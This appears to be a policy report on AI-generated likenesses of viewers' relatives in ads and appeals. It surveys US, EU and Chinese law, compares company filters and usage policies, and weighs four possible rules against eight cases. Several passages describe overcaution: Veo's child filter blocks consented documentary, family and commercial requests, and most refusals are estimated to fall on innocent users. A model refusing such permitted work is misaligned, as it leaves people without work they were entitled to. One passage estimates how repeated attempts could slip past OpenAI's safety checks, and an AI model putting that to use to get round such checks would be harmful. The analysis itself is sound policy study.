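In January 2011, Facebook launched "Sponsored Stories" for every member. If someone clicked a company's Like button, Facebook could show their friends a paid ad with their name, their profile picture and a statement that they liked the company. Angel Fraley clicked the button for Rosetta Stone, which sells language software, to get a free demonstration. Her friends then saw an ad stating that "Angel Frolicker", the name on her account, liked Rosetta Stone.

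Fraley and four other users, two of them minors, sued under section 3344. Facebook asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that people who weren't celebrities had to show that their names already had commercial value. Koh found no such requirement in the statute. She added that the plaintiffs had made a good case for that value anyway, largely by quoting Facebook's executives.

Mark Zuckerberg called a trusted referral "the Holy Grail of advertising". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people were 68% more likely to remember seeing an ad if it carried a friend's name, and 300% more likely to buy. These figures came from the company selling the ads, and the judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so they are not independent evidence of how well endorsements work.

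The plaintiffs argued that they were celebrities "to their friends". *Famous for Fifteen People*, a commentary in the Stanford Law Review's online edition, observed that this departs from the usual meaning of celebrity. California does not require consent for news, so Facebook argued that if Fraley was a celebrity to her friends, what she liked was news to them. Koh agreed that the plaintiffs could not claim to be celebrities while denying that they were public figures to the same people. But she held that using even newsworthy facts to sell something can lead to liability.

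The reasoning in Fraley applies at least as naturally to relatives, since a man's daughter is more of a celebrity to him than most of his Facebook friends are. But a claimant may still need evidence that the relative's face has commercial value. In Cohen v. Facebook, a similar case the same year, another judge dismissed claims by users whose names had appeared in promotions for Facebook's Friend Finder, because they had not shown how this harmed them. The brother on the television might likewise need to show that his face helps sell coats to his family. The best evidence would probably be the service's own records of which versions of the ad led to a purchase.

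Koh also distinguished the Sponsored Stories from cases in which companies had used people's data to advertise to those same people. Those claimants had struggled to show that they had lost anything, whereas Fraley's endorsement was valuable to advertisers and nobody had paid her for it. The brother is closer to Fraley than a Snapchat user who sees their own face in an ad, because the shop is using his face to reach somebody else. The Snapchat user is closer to the earlier claimants.

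Facebook also argued that members had agreed to the ads by accepting its terms of use, which the judge left as a disputed question of fact. Its final defence was section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content other people provide. The judge rejected this at that stage because the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook had helped create the ads by combining a name, a photo and a logo into an endorsement. A company that generates a new picture of someone's brother contributes far more to the content than Facebook allegedly did.

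### Fifteen dollars each

No court decided whether Facebook's Sponsored Stories broke the law, because the parties settled. The judge approved the settlement in *Fraley et al v. Facebook, Inc* (Seeborg, 2013). It covered about 150 million members, and Facebook paid $20 million. So few people filed claims that each claimant received $15, and most of the rest went to legal costs and to organisations that work on privacy and child safety.

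At the section's minimum of $750 each, damages for the whole group would have exceeded $112 billion, which Seeborg thought would threaten Facebook's existence. He doubted that the plaintiffs could have shown any meaningful harm or a lack of consent. On their best case, Facebook had made about $73 million from the alleged misuse, less than a dollar per member. A platform that puts relatives into ads on a large scale could therefore end up paying only a small fraction of the statutory minimum.

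Facebook also agreed to tell members more about when it used their names and pictures and to give them more control, but it did not have to ask their permission first. Seeborg acknowledged that an opt-in system would have removed the concern about consent, but he was deciding only whether the agreement was fair, not whether it was the best possible.

The strongest objections concerned children. According to Public Citizen's *Fraley v. Facebook*, the organisation represented six parents who did not want Facebook to use their teenagers' names and images without parental consent. They argued that the settlement allowed Facebook to keep breaking the laws of seven states, including California, New York and Tennessee. When some of them appealed, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to make each objector post a $32,000 bond, but the court refused.

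Judge Seeborg thought the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) might be an obstacle to the parents' argument. COPPA requires online services to get parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and it overrides inconsistent state rules. Facebook could therefore argue that states may not require parental consent for a fifteen-year-old, but Seeborg didn't decide the point.

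In *Fraley v. Batman* (January 2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld Facebook's settlement, finding it "not clear" that the company's use of minors' names and likenesses had violated California law. Judge Carlos Bea dissented, according to EPIC's *Court Upholds Facebook Settlement, Allows Continued Use of Kids' Images in Ads* (2016). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Sieniuc's *High Court Won't Review $20M Facebook Deal Over Kids' Info* (2016)).

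COPPA would not help the nine-year-old in the coat much, because it applies to information that a service collects from a child, and her father uploaded the photos. Her main protection in California is section 3344, which requires parental consent that her father can give.

### Tennessee and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names, photographs and likenesses. It covers every individual, famous or not. Unlike California's section 3344, it explicitly covers fundraising and soliciting donations as well as advertising. A hospice that used a living woman's likeness without her permission to ask her son for money could be liable in Tennessee, but might not be in California, where a donation is not obviously a purchase of goods or services. For advertising and fundraising, the Act covers uses aimed at someone other than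 the person depicted, so it applies more clearly to a daughter's face shown to her father than to a user's own face shown back to that user.

The ELVIS Act also covers people who make an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public. It covers a tool only if the tool's primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness without authorisation. A general image model probably doesn't qualify, but an app that sold clips of other people's relatives without the relatives' permission might.

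Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer" conspicuously if they know an ad contains one. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law was a response to invented actors, and it defines a synthetic performer as one who is not recognisable as any identifiable real performer, so it probably doesn't cover a generated version of a viewer's son.

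A much older New York law protects the son. It requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade, and a parent or guardian signs for a minor. Because consent must be written, uploading a photo would not by itself count as agreement, though a father could still sign for his daughter.

The federal rules on automated phone calls are unusual because they depend on the consent of the person called. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under those rules. A campaign generally needs a grandmother's consent before it sends an automated message to her mobile phone in her grandson's voice, though she has no comparable right over a video in her social media feed.

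### Why most grandmothers are not "personalities"

Laws on the likenesses of dead people mostly protect property that the heirs can sell. California's statute, *CA CIVIL s 3344.1*, requires consent before anyone uses a "deceased personality" in advertising, meaning someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death. The state revised the law in 2025 to deal with digital replicas, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap.

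New York also protects deceased personalities whose likenesses have commercial value and who lived in the state when they died. In December 2025, it strengthened the requirement to get consent from heirs or executors before using a dead person's likeness commercially. A film star's family can use these laws without much difficulty. Bianca's grandmother Laura, from the scenario about a simulated grandmother who recommends takeaways, would have trouble qualifying, because nobody paid to use her voice while she was alive.

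Laura's family could use the argument from Fraley. If a user's endorsement has value to advertisers who want to reach her friends, then Laura's voice has value to a delivery company that wants to reach her granddaughter. A court might accept that, but the Fraley plaintiffs were alive and had figures from Facebook's executives. Permission to use Laura's voice would also come from her heirs, who may include the viewer or the relative who requested the clip.

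### Two bills on digital copies

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES bill, which would create a federal right over voice and likeness, on 18 June 2026 (McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) reported that the bill would protect all Americans, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a cosponsor, mentioned students as well as songwriters. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

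In July, the NO FAKES Act was awaiting consideration by the full Senate, as Siler reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). A few senators had raised the same free-speech objections as civil-liberties groups but believed they could resolve them before a vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

The version introduced in 2025 applied beyond advertising, so it could have covered a charity's appeal or a relative's public post. It also limited licences for minors to five years and ended them when the child turned 18, so a girl whose father had licensed her face to a shop could have decided for herself at that age. But its main prohibition covered copies made available to the public, and a clip sent to one man's phone may not meet that condition.

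Denmark's government introduced a bill with similar aims in October 2026. It would protect everyone's appearance and voice against lifelike imitations shared without permission, and it still needed parliament's approval that month (The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*, 2026). Somebody had turned a picture of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video without her consent. She hopes the bill will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

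The Danish proposal concerns sharing rather than selling, so it could apply to a campaign, a charity or a relative. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that the bill exempts satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the content is misinformation that seriously endangers others. The woman who wanted to make a film about her father's drinking might try to rely on the exception for social criticism. A 2025 draft covered imitations made available to the public. If the bill keeps that wording, it probably wouldn't cover a clip that a wife shows only to her husband.

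| Law | Status | Does it protect private individuals? | Does it cover persuasion that isn't commercial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344 | In force | Yes, while they are alive | No, and it exempts political campaigns |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force | Yes | Yes, for fundraising and some publication |
| New York, synthetic performers | In force | No, it concerns invented people | No |
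| New York, deceased personalities | In force | Only if their likeness has commercial value | Mostly not |
| NO FAKES bill | Before the Senate in July 2026 | Yes | Yes in the 2025 version, if made public |
| Danish bill | Before parliament in October 2026 | Yes | Yes, if shared |

Under California's section 3344, a shop needs a young man's consent to show his mother a picture of him recommending a coat. The section exempts political campaigns, so a candidate doesn't need the son's consent under it to show her a picture of him asking for her vote. The son might have a common-law claim, which also covers use for noncommercial advantage, though a campaign would argue that the Constitution strongly protects political speech.

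### What Europe counts as manipulation

One ban in the European Union's AI Act protects viewers rather than the people depicted. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and materially distorts their behaviour. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion does not have to be intentional.

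The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend or relative, leading to scams and significant harm. That example plainly covers a fraudster who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice. It is less clear whether the ban covers a labelled ad in which a real insurer uses the likeness of a man's daughter to sell him a policy at a normal price. He isn't deceived about who is speaking, and buying a policy he didn't much need may not count as significant harm.

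Another example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely in that case, even if quitting is unpleasant. By the same reasoning, the smoker's clip of his daughter should be lawful, especially since he requested it. The ban thus resembles the harm view, because it depends on how the content affects the viewer, regardless of whether the daughter consented.

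A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. It could protect a confused elderly woman from a generated grandson who asks for her savings. The ban doesn't list grief, so an appeal to a recently widowed man of fifty would usually be covered only if it met the conditions of the first ban. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

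In June 2026, the European Parliament also voted to ban AI for sexualised deepfakes, as Kammer reported in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). The ban does not cover non-sexual content, such as an insurance advert featuring a viewer's daughter.

### Labels, households and children in Europe

The AI Act also requires businesses to disclose deepfakes they make with AI, and it set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would have given some existing generators more time to add machine-readable marks, but would not have delayed the duty to tell viewers. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles a real person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic image of a man's daughter in a coat qualifies, but a claymation version of her probably doesn't.

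The notice must be clear and reach the viewer no later than the first time they see the content. It has to disclose only that the content is artificial, not that the shop chose the daughter because her father had ignored ads featuring his brother. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, so a wife doesn't have to label the clip of her son that she shows her husband.

European data-protection law has a similar gap for families because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to purely personal or household activity. In 2003, the EU's highest court held in Lindqvist that publishing information about people on the open internet falls outside this exemption, but a clip that stays within the family will often be exempt. The exemption covers the wife but not the company that makes the clip for her. The company still needs a legal basis for processing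 her son's face, and her upload alone does not provide one.

The GDPR also gives people an unconditional right to stop companies from using their data for direct marketing. An adult daughter could use it to keep her face out of ads aimed at her father, and he could use it to stop the profiling that put her in them. It is one of the few rights that the viewer and the depicted relative share. But they can't object to an ad until they know about it, and by then the father may already have bought what it was selling. Dead relatives have no rights under the GDPR, although individual countries can make rules for them.

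Two European rules on children come close to prohibiting this kind of ad, but neither does. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. This ban doesn't stop a platform from profiling a nine-year-old to advertise ponies to her father. The EU's consumer law also forbids ads that directly urge children to persuade their parents to buy something, but it doesn't address an ad in which a generated version of the girl asks her father for a pony and the real girl has never heard of the advertiser.

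### China's rules on virtual relatives

China has the most direct rule about generated family members. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban companies from providing virtual family members or partners to anyone under 18, even with parental consent, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other human-like services.

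The measures also prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Unlike the European ban, this prohibition does not expressly require significant harm, but the penalties are much lower. Unless other laws provide for more, the fine is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

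The Chinese authorities' draft of December 2025 would also have barred companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users. Latham & Watkins list much milder duties in the final text, which requires companies to guide elderly users towards healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Companies may therefore simulate relatives, including dead ones, for elderly users but not for children.

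The change allows an elderly person to choose such comfort, but it also removes a rule that would have stopped a company from using a simulated grandson to win a lonely woman's trust. A company that used the simulation to sell her overpriced supplements could still break the ban on manipulation. But the authorities would have to show that her decision was unreasonable and harmed her, which is harder than showing that the grandson was simulated.

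These rules apply only to services that provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover a single ad in which a boy's generated mother recommends a toy, or an image tool that a shop uses to make it. Both fall under China's older rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023. Under them, services that offer face or voice editing must prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The service only has to give the prompt, so in practice this may amount to little more than attested consent.

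Another draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's measures for "digital virtual human" services, could cover more of these cases. The consultation ran from 3 April to 6 May 2026, and in July Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, still listed the responses as being processed.

### What falls between the laws

Likeness laws give rights to the person depicted, not the viewer. If an ad featuring a woman's likeness plays once on her father's phone, he has the evidence, but she may never learn of the ad unless he mentions it.

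A young child has the opposite problem, because the person who could complain for her is often the one who agreed. Suppose a riding school in Europe shows a father an ad with an honest price and, with his consent, a picture of his daughter on a pony, labelled as AI-generated. The AI Act gives no clear reason to stop the ad, because the label is correct and the likely harm is small. Nor does the ban on profiling minors, because the viewer is an adult. Data-protection authorities might still ask whether the father could validly consent for his daughter when he was the customer.

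These rules mostly don't cover clips made within a family unless the clips involve fraud, threats or harassment. For example, when the mother who wanted a house deposit shows her father a generated plea from his granddaughter, she is acting privately, not advertising, and she can consent for the girl.

Regulators may also struggle to inspect ads made for a single viewer. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of the ads they show and to keep the recipients' personal data out of it. If an ad shows a man's daughter in his kitchen, the platform cannot publish it in full without showing strangers his child and his home.

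## What models block today and how four rules would decide eight cases

Much of this content is lawful or hard for regulators to find, so whether people can make it depends largely on a few companies' filters and written policies. None of these companies appears to have a rule about showing viewers their own relatives. Their filters are designed to catch other things, such as images of children, famous faces, nudity and fraud, but they also block some family clips as a side effect.

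### What a model has to go on

A model receives a prompt, any reference images and any instructions from the deployer. A prompt about "my dad" states a family tie, and a script in which a girl says "Please, Dad" shows that the clip is a plea meant for her father. Software can estimate from a photo whether someone is a child. The deployer may have specified that the tool makes greeting cards or advertisements.

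The model usually can't check any of this. It has no record of whether the girl agreed and no information about who will watch the result. A clip addressed to "Dad" could go to the requester's own father or to a stranger whose daughter has a public Instagram account.

Deployers often know more, for example from family labels or payment records. But they have to pass that information to the model if they want it to act on it, which isn't always easy. Many models accept system instructions, which a deployer writes once and which apply to every request. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* lists them as unsupported on that model, so a deployer has to add its rules to each prompt, next to the user's own words, or run a separate filter first.

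### Checks before and after generation

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several checks on requests for ChatGPT images. A language model first reads the request and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a second model examines the text and any uploaded photos together to judge what the requester is trying to do. After the image model produces a picture, the second model checks that too before the user sees it.

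Checking both the prompt before generation and the image afterward catches more violations than either check alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the previous version in which prompts designed to break the rules produced 685 violating images. The prompt check alone would have caught 529 of them and the image check alone 598. Together they caught 658, including 60 that only the prompt check caught.

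These figures probably understate how much the prompt check matters for family appeals. A finished picture of a crying girl looks much the same whether she is pleading with her father or has dropped an ice cream. A prompt such as "make her beg my dad to quit" may be the only sign that the picture is an appeal.

OpenAI tested Images 2.5, released in September 2026, with similar prompts. One category covers fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, as well as religious figures, attempts to trick the model and some other requests. In that category, 74.5% of prompts to the main model led to a harmless image and the system blocked another 23.9%. The remaining 1.64% produced a violating image that the user would have seen. The figure for Images 2.0 was 2.08%, but chance could explain the difference. Among political prompts to the main model, 0.35% produced such an image.

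A 1.64% failure rate is low for one attempt but less reassuring if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.64% chance of getting through, a requester would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in 42 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can close an account that keeps breaking its rules.

These results provide little evidence about relatives in particular. OpenAI did not measure whether the people depicted had agreed, and a grader can't tell that from an image. A picture of a woman recommending an insurer might be a licensed advertisement or a misuse of her face. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its filters wrongly blocked legitimate requests. Readers need that figure to judge whether the filters are any good for families, because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on violating images shown.

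### Google's age settings

Google's limits on who can appear in videos from its Veo model depend heavily on age. The personGeneration setting controls which people the model may show. Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* requires developers to use "allow_all", which includes children, when they start from a written prompt, and "allow_adult" when they start from a photo. A developer can therefore generate an invented boy from a description but can't animate a photo of a real one. In the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, Google permits only adults, even for written prompts.

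Business customers can ask for an exception. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, the child filter rejects a request unless the customer has selected "allow_all" and Google has put the project on an approved list. Another filter rejects realistic depictions of prominent people.

The film company tanukifilms asked for such an exception in *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. For its documentary "Tell me about mom", it wanted to animate childhood photos of women who are now mothers and grandmothers. Their younger selves would sit in the interview chair, listen to the questions and nod, smile or look bored. According to the company, the women had supplied the photos and signed releases that covered the animation, but Veo's child filter blocked the request.

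The film isn't persuasive content, but the case shows that a filter based on age can fail to account for consent. The women are adults and had agreed, but the filter responded to how old they looked in the photos.

In the forum post *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, Erkut_Melek described a Turkish service that does try to persuade. Parents upload a photo of their child, and the service turns the child into a cartoon character in a story about brushing teeth or eating vegetables. The child is presumably also the viewer. The parents approve the character beforehand, and only they receive the finished video. Veo still rejected the cartoon, and someone replied that requests involving children usually need a special policy review.

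The filter can also block images of people who don't exist. An advertiser reported in *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard* that Veo wouldn't animate a picture of a grandfather and grandson on a forest path, although Google's image model had generated it.

Some users report problems with adults too. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, Conde asked Google to lift a block on videos of his own colleagues, who had consented in writing. Someone replying on the forum doubted that any programme for such exceptions existed. In *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, matstops complained that the system was mistaking private people for public figures.

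All these accounts come from people who wanted Google to lift a block, so they can't show how often the filters are wrong. But some of these users had plausible evidence of consent and no obvious way to present it.

Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends Gemini Omni Flash by default and Veo for particular tasks. The published limits for Omni Flash rule out uploaded pictures of minors only in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Elsewhere, a developer may be able to use a child's photo that Veo would reject.

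Omni Flash is more restrictive about voices. Developers can't give it a recording to imitate. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says Google DeepMind is also withholding the model's ability to change what people say in existing videos until the company better understands how to offer this safely. A woman might therefore see her son speak in a generated video, but not in his own voice.

### What the written policies forbid

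Companies' written policies cover more than their filters can detect. The main policies to compare with OpenAI's are Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which sets the rules for xAI's products. Anthropic's policy is relevant even when its model produces only text, because that text can be the script for a clip that another company's model generates. For Meta, the table lists only the protections the company cited when critics objected to Muse Image.

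| Company | Using someone's likeness | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans use without consent if it could confuse people about what is authentic | Bans manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities |
| Google | Bans undisclosed impersonation of the living or dead in order to deceive | Bans fraud and misleading activities, with no separate clause on manipulation |
| Anthropic | Bans impersonation that misleads people, with no general consent rule | Bans products that use manipulative techniques to impair decisions |
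| Meta, according to Axios | Claims protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people | None cited |
| xAI, under SpaceXSI | Bans deceptive impersonation, false light and violations of the right of publicity | Bans fabricated endorsements, with no separate clause on manipulation |

The policies differ on a labelled ad, made without the daughter's permission, in which she recommends an insurer to her father. The label weakens any complaint under Google's and Anthropic's impersonation clauses, and probably under OpenAI's likeness clause, because the father knows the clip is artificial. OpenAI and Anthropic could still object that the ad manipulates him, but they would have to decide what counts as manipulation. xAI has no manipulation clause, but its policy fits this ad most directly, because the insurer invented the daughter's endorsement and may have violated her right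 of publicity.

The policies also differ on emotional targeting and elections. Anthropic forbids customers from building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI has a similar restriction, but only for workplaces and schools, so that clause wouldn't stop an insurer from guessing a father's mood at home. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning altogether. Anthropic's election rules forbid content faked to look like it came from candidates, officials, campaigns or news outlets, but don't mention voters' relatives. Its general ban on misleading impersonation could still cover a fake video of a son asking for his mother's vote.

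A policy helps the relative shown only if someone enforces it. Google's enforcement help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without their consent as misuse. Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, but neither can normally tell from a photo whether a wife has agreed to her husband using her image.

Adults can complain to Google if somebody has generated their likeness in the Gemini app without their consent, but children can't. The complainant has to pass a selfie check and upload the image or video, so a woman complaining about her husband's clip needs a copy of it, which may exist only on his phone. Google may restrict the account of the person who made the content, but doesn't treat the complaint as a request to remove it.

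Much of the enforcement of likeness rules has concerned sexual images. In January 2026, for example, xAI blocked its Grok chatbot from making sexualised images of real people after widespread criticism, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Such images are easier to recognise than an improper family appeal because the violation is visible in the picture.

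### What mistakes cost

If misuse is rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks can be proper ones. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 family requests, of which 5,000 are improper. Its filter blocks 90% of the improper requests and 2% of the others.

| | Improper requests | Proper requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
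| Blocked | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Allowed | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |

About 82% of the refusals would go to people who had done nothing wrong. The filter could still be worth using, since a fraud usually harms a family more than a blocked birthday video does. It would do more good than harm if stopping one improper request mattered more than refusing about 4.4 proper ones.

More of the filter's refusals are correct when misuse is more common. Suppose the same filter handles 10,000 requests for ads aimed at individual families, and 2,000 of them are improper. It would stop 1,800 improper requests and 160 proper ones, so about 92% of its refusals would be correct. This is a reason to apply stricter checks to advertisers than to people making cards, though nobody has published the real share of improper requests for either group.

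A service can also limit the harm of wrongly flagging a request by asking for the depicted relative's consent before it refuses. If 80% of the 19,900 wrongly blocked requesters could get that consent, only 3,980 would go without the clip. Most fraudsters would fail the check. But it wouldn't help a family whose relative had died, and a violent husband might bully his daughter into approving a plea to her mother.

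### Four possible rules

The three views lead to different rules for models, and a fourth rule applies to the businesses that use them:

- The no-pleas rule makes models refuse to show any relative urging the viewer to do something. It is a narrow version of the refusal view.
- The consent rule requires verified consent from every relative shown in persuasive content. For a child, the service must ask both the child and a parent who is not the viewer and has nothing to gain. A dead person must have left permission.
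- The harm rule makes models refuse deception, threats and exploitation, and allow everything else.
- The deployer rule leaves generation open but bars deployers from using generated relatives in paid or political targeting.

Eight cases show where these rules disagree. Their details matter:

1. A woman makes her father a birthday card showing his grandchildren in a rocket.
2. A seven-year-old boy wants a clip in which he asks his grandfather, in Punjabi, to stop smoking.
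3. A father wants to scare his six-year-old son into looking before he crosses the road. He requests a realistic clip of the boy's mother lying injured beside a car.
4. A charity pays to show a man his own daughter in a refugee camp. She says nothing, but a caption asks for money.
5. A furniture shop pays to show a couple and their teenage children on one of its sofas.
6. A campaign pays to show a woman her late mother asking her to vote for its candidate.
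7. A widower makes a clip of his late wife encouraging him to leave the house more.
8. Somebody requests a recording in which a man's voice asks his sister for £2,000.

The table assumes that the charity, the shop and the campaign all label their content as AI-generated.

| Case | No-pleas rule | Consent rule | Harm rule | Deployer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday card | Allow | Allow, because it isn't persuasive | Allow | Allow |
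| Grandchild's stop-smoking plea | Refuse | Allow if the boy and a suitable parent agree | Allow | Allow |
| Road-safety scare for a child | Allow, because the mother asks for nothing | Allow if the mother agrees | Refuse, because it exploits a young child's fear | Allow |
| Viewer's child as a refugee | Allow, because the girl is silent | Refuse unless she and a suitable parent agree | Uncertain | Refuse |
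| Household in a furniture ad | Allow | Refuse unless the whole family has given the required consent | Allow | Refuse |
| Dead mother asking for a vote | Refuse | Refuse unless she left permission | Uncertain | Refuse |
| Widower's encouragement from his late wife | Refuse | Refuse unless she left permission | Allow | Allow |
| Brother's voice asking for money | Refuse | Allow if the brother agrees | Refuse if the request looks deceptive | Allow |

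### Why the rules disagree

All four rules allow the birthday card, but the consent rule might still make it harder to create. A service that can't reliably tell a card from an advertisement may require consent every time. The woman would then need approval for each grandchild before she could show them in a rocket.

Only the harm rule stops the road-safety scare. The other rules give no reason to refuse, because the mother in the clip says nothing, she may have agreed to appear, and nobody has paid for it. But the clip can still harm a six-year-old who thinks he has seen his mother hit by a car. Existing violence filters might block the clip if it showed blood, but they might miss a version in which she lay still.

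A model receives similar requests for the clips of the late wife and the late mother, each with a photo of a dead woman and a script in which she urges somebody to act. The no-pleas and consent rules mostly treat the two clips the same way. A supporter of the harm rule or the deployer rule would point out that the widower chose to hear from his wife, while the campaign chose the message for someone else.

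Under the consent rule, few widowers could make such a clip. This protects a wife who would have hated the idea, but it also blocks the clip when she would have been glad to help and never thought to write that down. The deployer rule lets the widower make the clip, and protects his wife only if an advertiser or a campaign wants to use her likeness.

The harm rule doesn't clearly decide the case of the mother's plea for a vote. The daughter would know from a label that her mother never recorded the clip. But the clip would still misrepresent her mother's politics if her mother had always voted for the other party, and a model can't check how she voted. OpenAI's existing ban on political campaigning avoids this problem because it excludes the request whatever the mother believed.

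The charity ad is difficult for another reason. On Noggle's account, the question is whether the father's emotion suits the situation, and reasonable people could disagree. A defender could argue that seeing his daughter in a camp helps him understand what refugee parents fear, which is relevant to whether he should give. A critic would reply that the ad makes him afraid for a child who is in no danger, and that he may give to relieve that fear without thinking about refugees. The sofa ad is less worrying under the harm rule because it is less likely to distress anyone.

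The no-pleas rule doesn't cover the charity ad or the sofa ad because nobody in the pictures speaks. The deployer rule covers both, and nobody has to judge what a silent picture is for.

The deployer rule does worst on the brother's request for money, which it allows because no deployer has chosen to target the sister. Fraud laws still apply, but usually only after she has lost the money. The harm rule works if the script is obviously suspicious, for example if the brother says he has had an accident and begs her not to tell their parents. It may fail if he just asks for a loan until Friday. Verified consent handles both scripts, because the brother himself would have to approve the recording.

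Veo's child filter produces a different pattern, which does not match any of the four rules on persuasion. When given photos, it would tend to block the card, the boy's plea, the refugee ad and the sofa ad, because all of them show children. It would not block the content showing the injured mother or either of the dead women on the basis of age alone. The filter may still be a sensible protection against sexual abuse and other risks to children.

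### How a deployer could apply its rule

Platforms already know which content is paid, but to apply the deployer rule they would also have to detect when an advertisement contains a viewer's relative, which is harder. They could compare faces in ads with faces in viewers' photo libraries, but this protection would require scanning private family pictures.

Keeping those pictures out of the advertising system from the start would be better. A photo service could let a mother put her son in a birthday card but block its advertising tools from using the album, the family labels or anything she made with them. Engineers could test this by creating dummy accounts with labelled albums and checking whether any of the faces appear in ads.

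An outside advertiser might still supply its own picture of the boy. To discourage this, a platform could require any ad with a recognisable generated person to be shown unchanged to perhaps at least 10,000 people. That figure is arbitrary, but an insurer gains little by showing one man's daughter to 10,000 strangers. The platform would not need facial recognition or family records to enforce the rule, and ordinary ads with actors would easily meet it.

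Meta's tagging feature shows why it helps to have separate rules for generation and advertising. Before Meta withdrew it, PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Image Model Puts Instagram to Work* pointed out that the system that let a friend use someone's photos for a birthday invitation could also let a brand use a creator's public profile in an ad. A rule for the advertising platform can block the ad while still allowing the invitation.

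The rule would need to define "paid" carefully. A hospice might raise money by emailing a man a clip of his late mother, without paying to place it. An influencer might get a free holiday in return for using a generated relative to recommend a product to the rest of the family. The rule should therefore cover purchased advertising space, an organisation's own marketing, and any arrangement in which the requester receives something of value.

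Model companies could put the same restriction in their contracts with deployers. They could also make exceptions for particular projects. OpenAI already does this for some uses it otherwise prohibits, but only for the approved partner, use and conditions. For example, a road-safety charity could ask to show parents their own children, and the company could require labels, consent from each family and a report on how viewers reacted. A business that runs its own model would not be bound by these contracts, so only the platforms that carry its ads could stop it.

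### Explaining a refusal

Google's Veo messages are an example of poor refusals. Google Cloud's sample message contains a notice that the image violates its guidelines, an invitation to give feedback and an eight-digit support code. The user has to look up the code to learn which filter was responsible. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a customer had worked out that the child filter was the problem but couldn't file a support ticket without a paid plan, and Google's chat support couldn't change the setting.

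A good refusal would identify the part of the request that caused it. The boy's parents need to know whether the problem is his age, his voice or that he is asking for something. The wording should also avoid accusing them. Anthropic's policy states that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules.

The refusal should then offer the closest alternative the service can provide. Under the no-pleas rule, the boy's parents might read: "We don't make videos of relatives asking someone to change a habit. You can film your son asking in English, and we can add Punjabi subtitles." Under the consent rule, the service could offer to make the clip and ask the boy and the appropriate parent to approve it.

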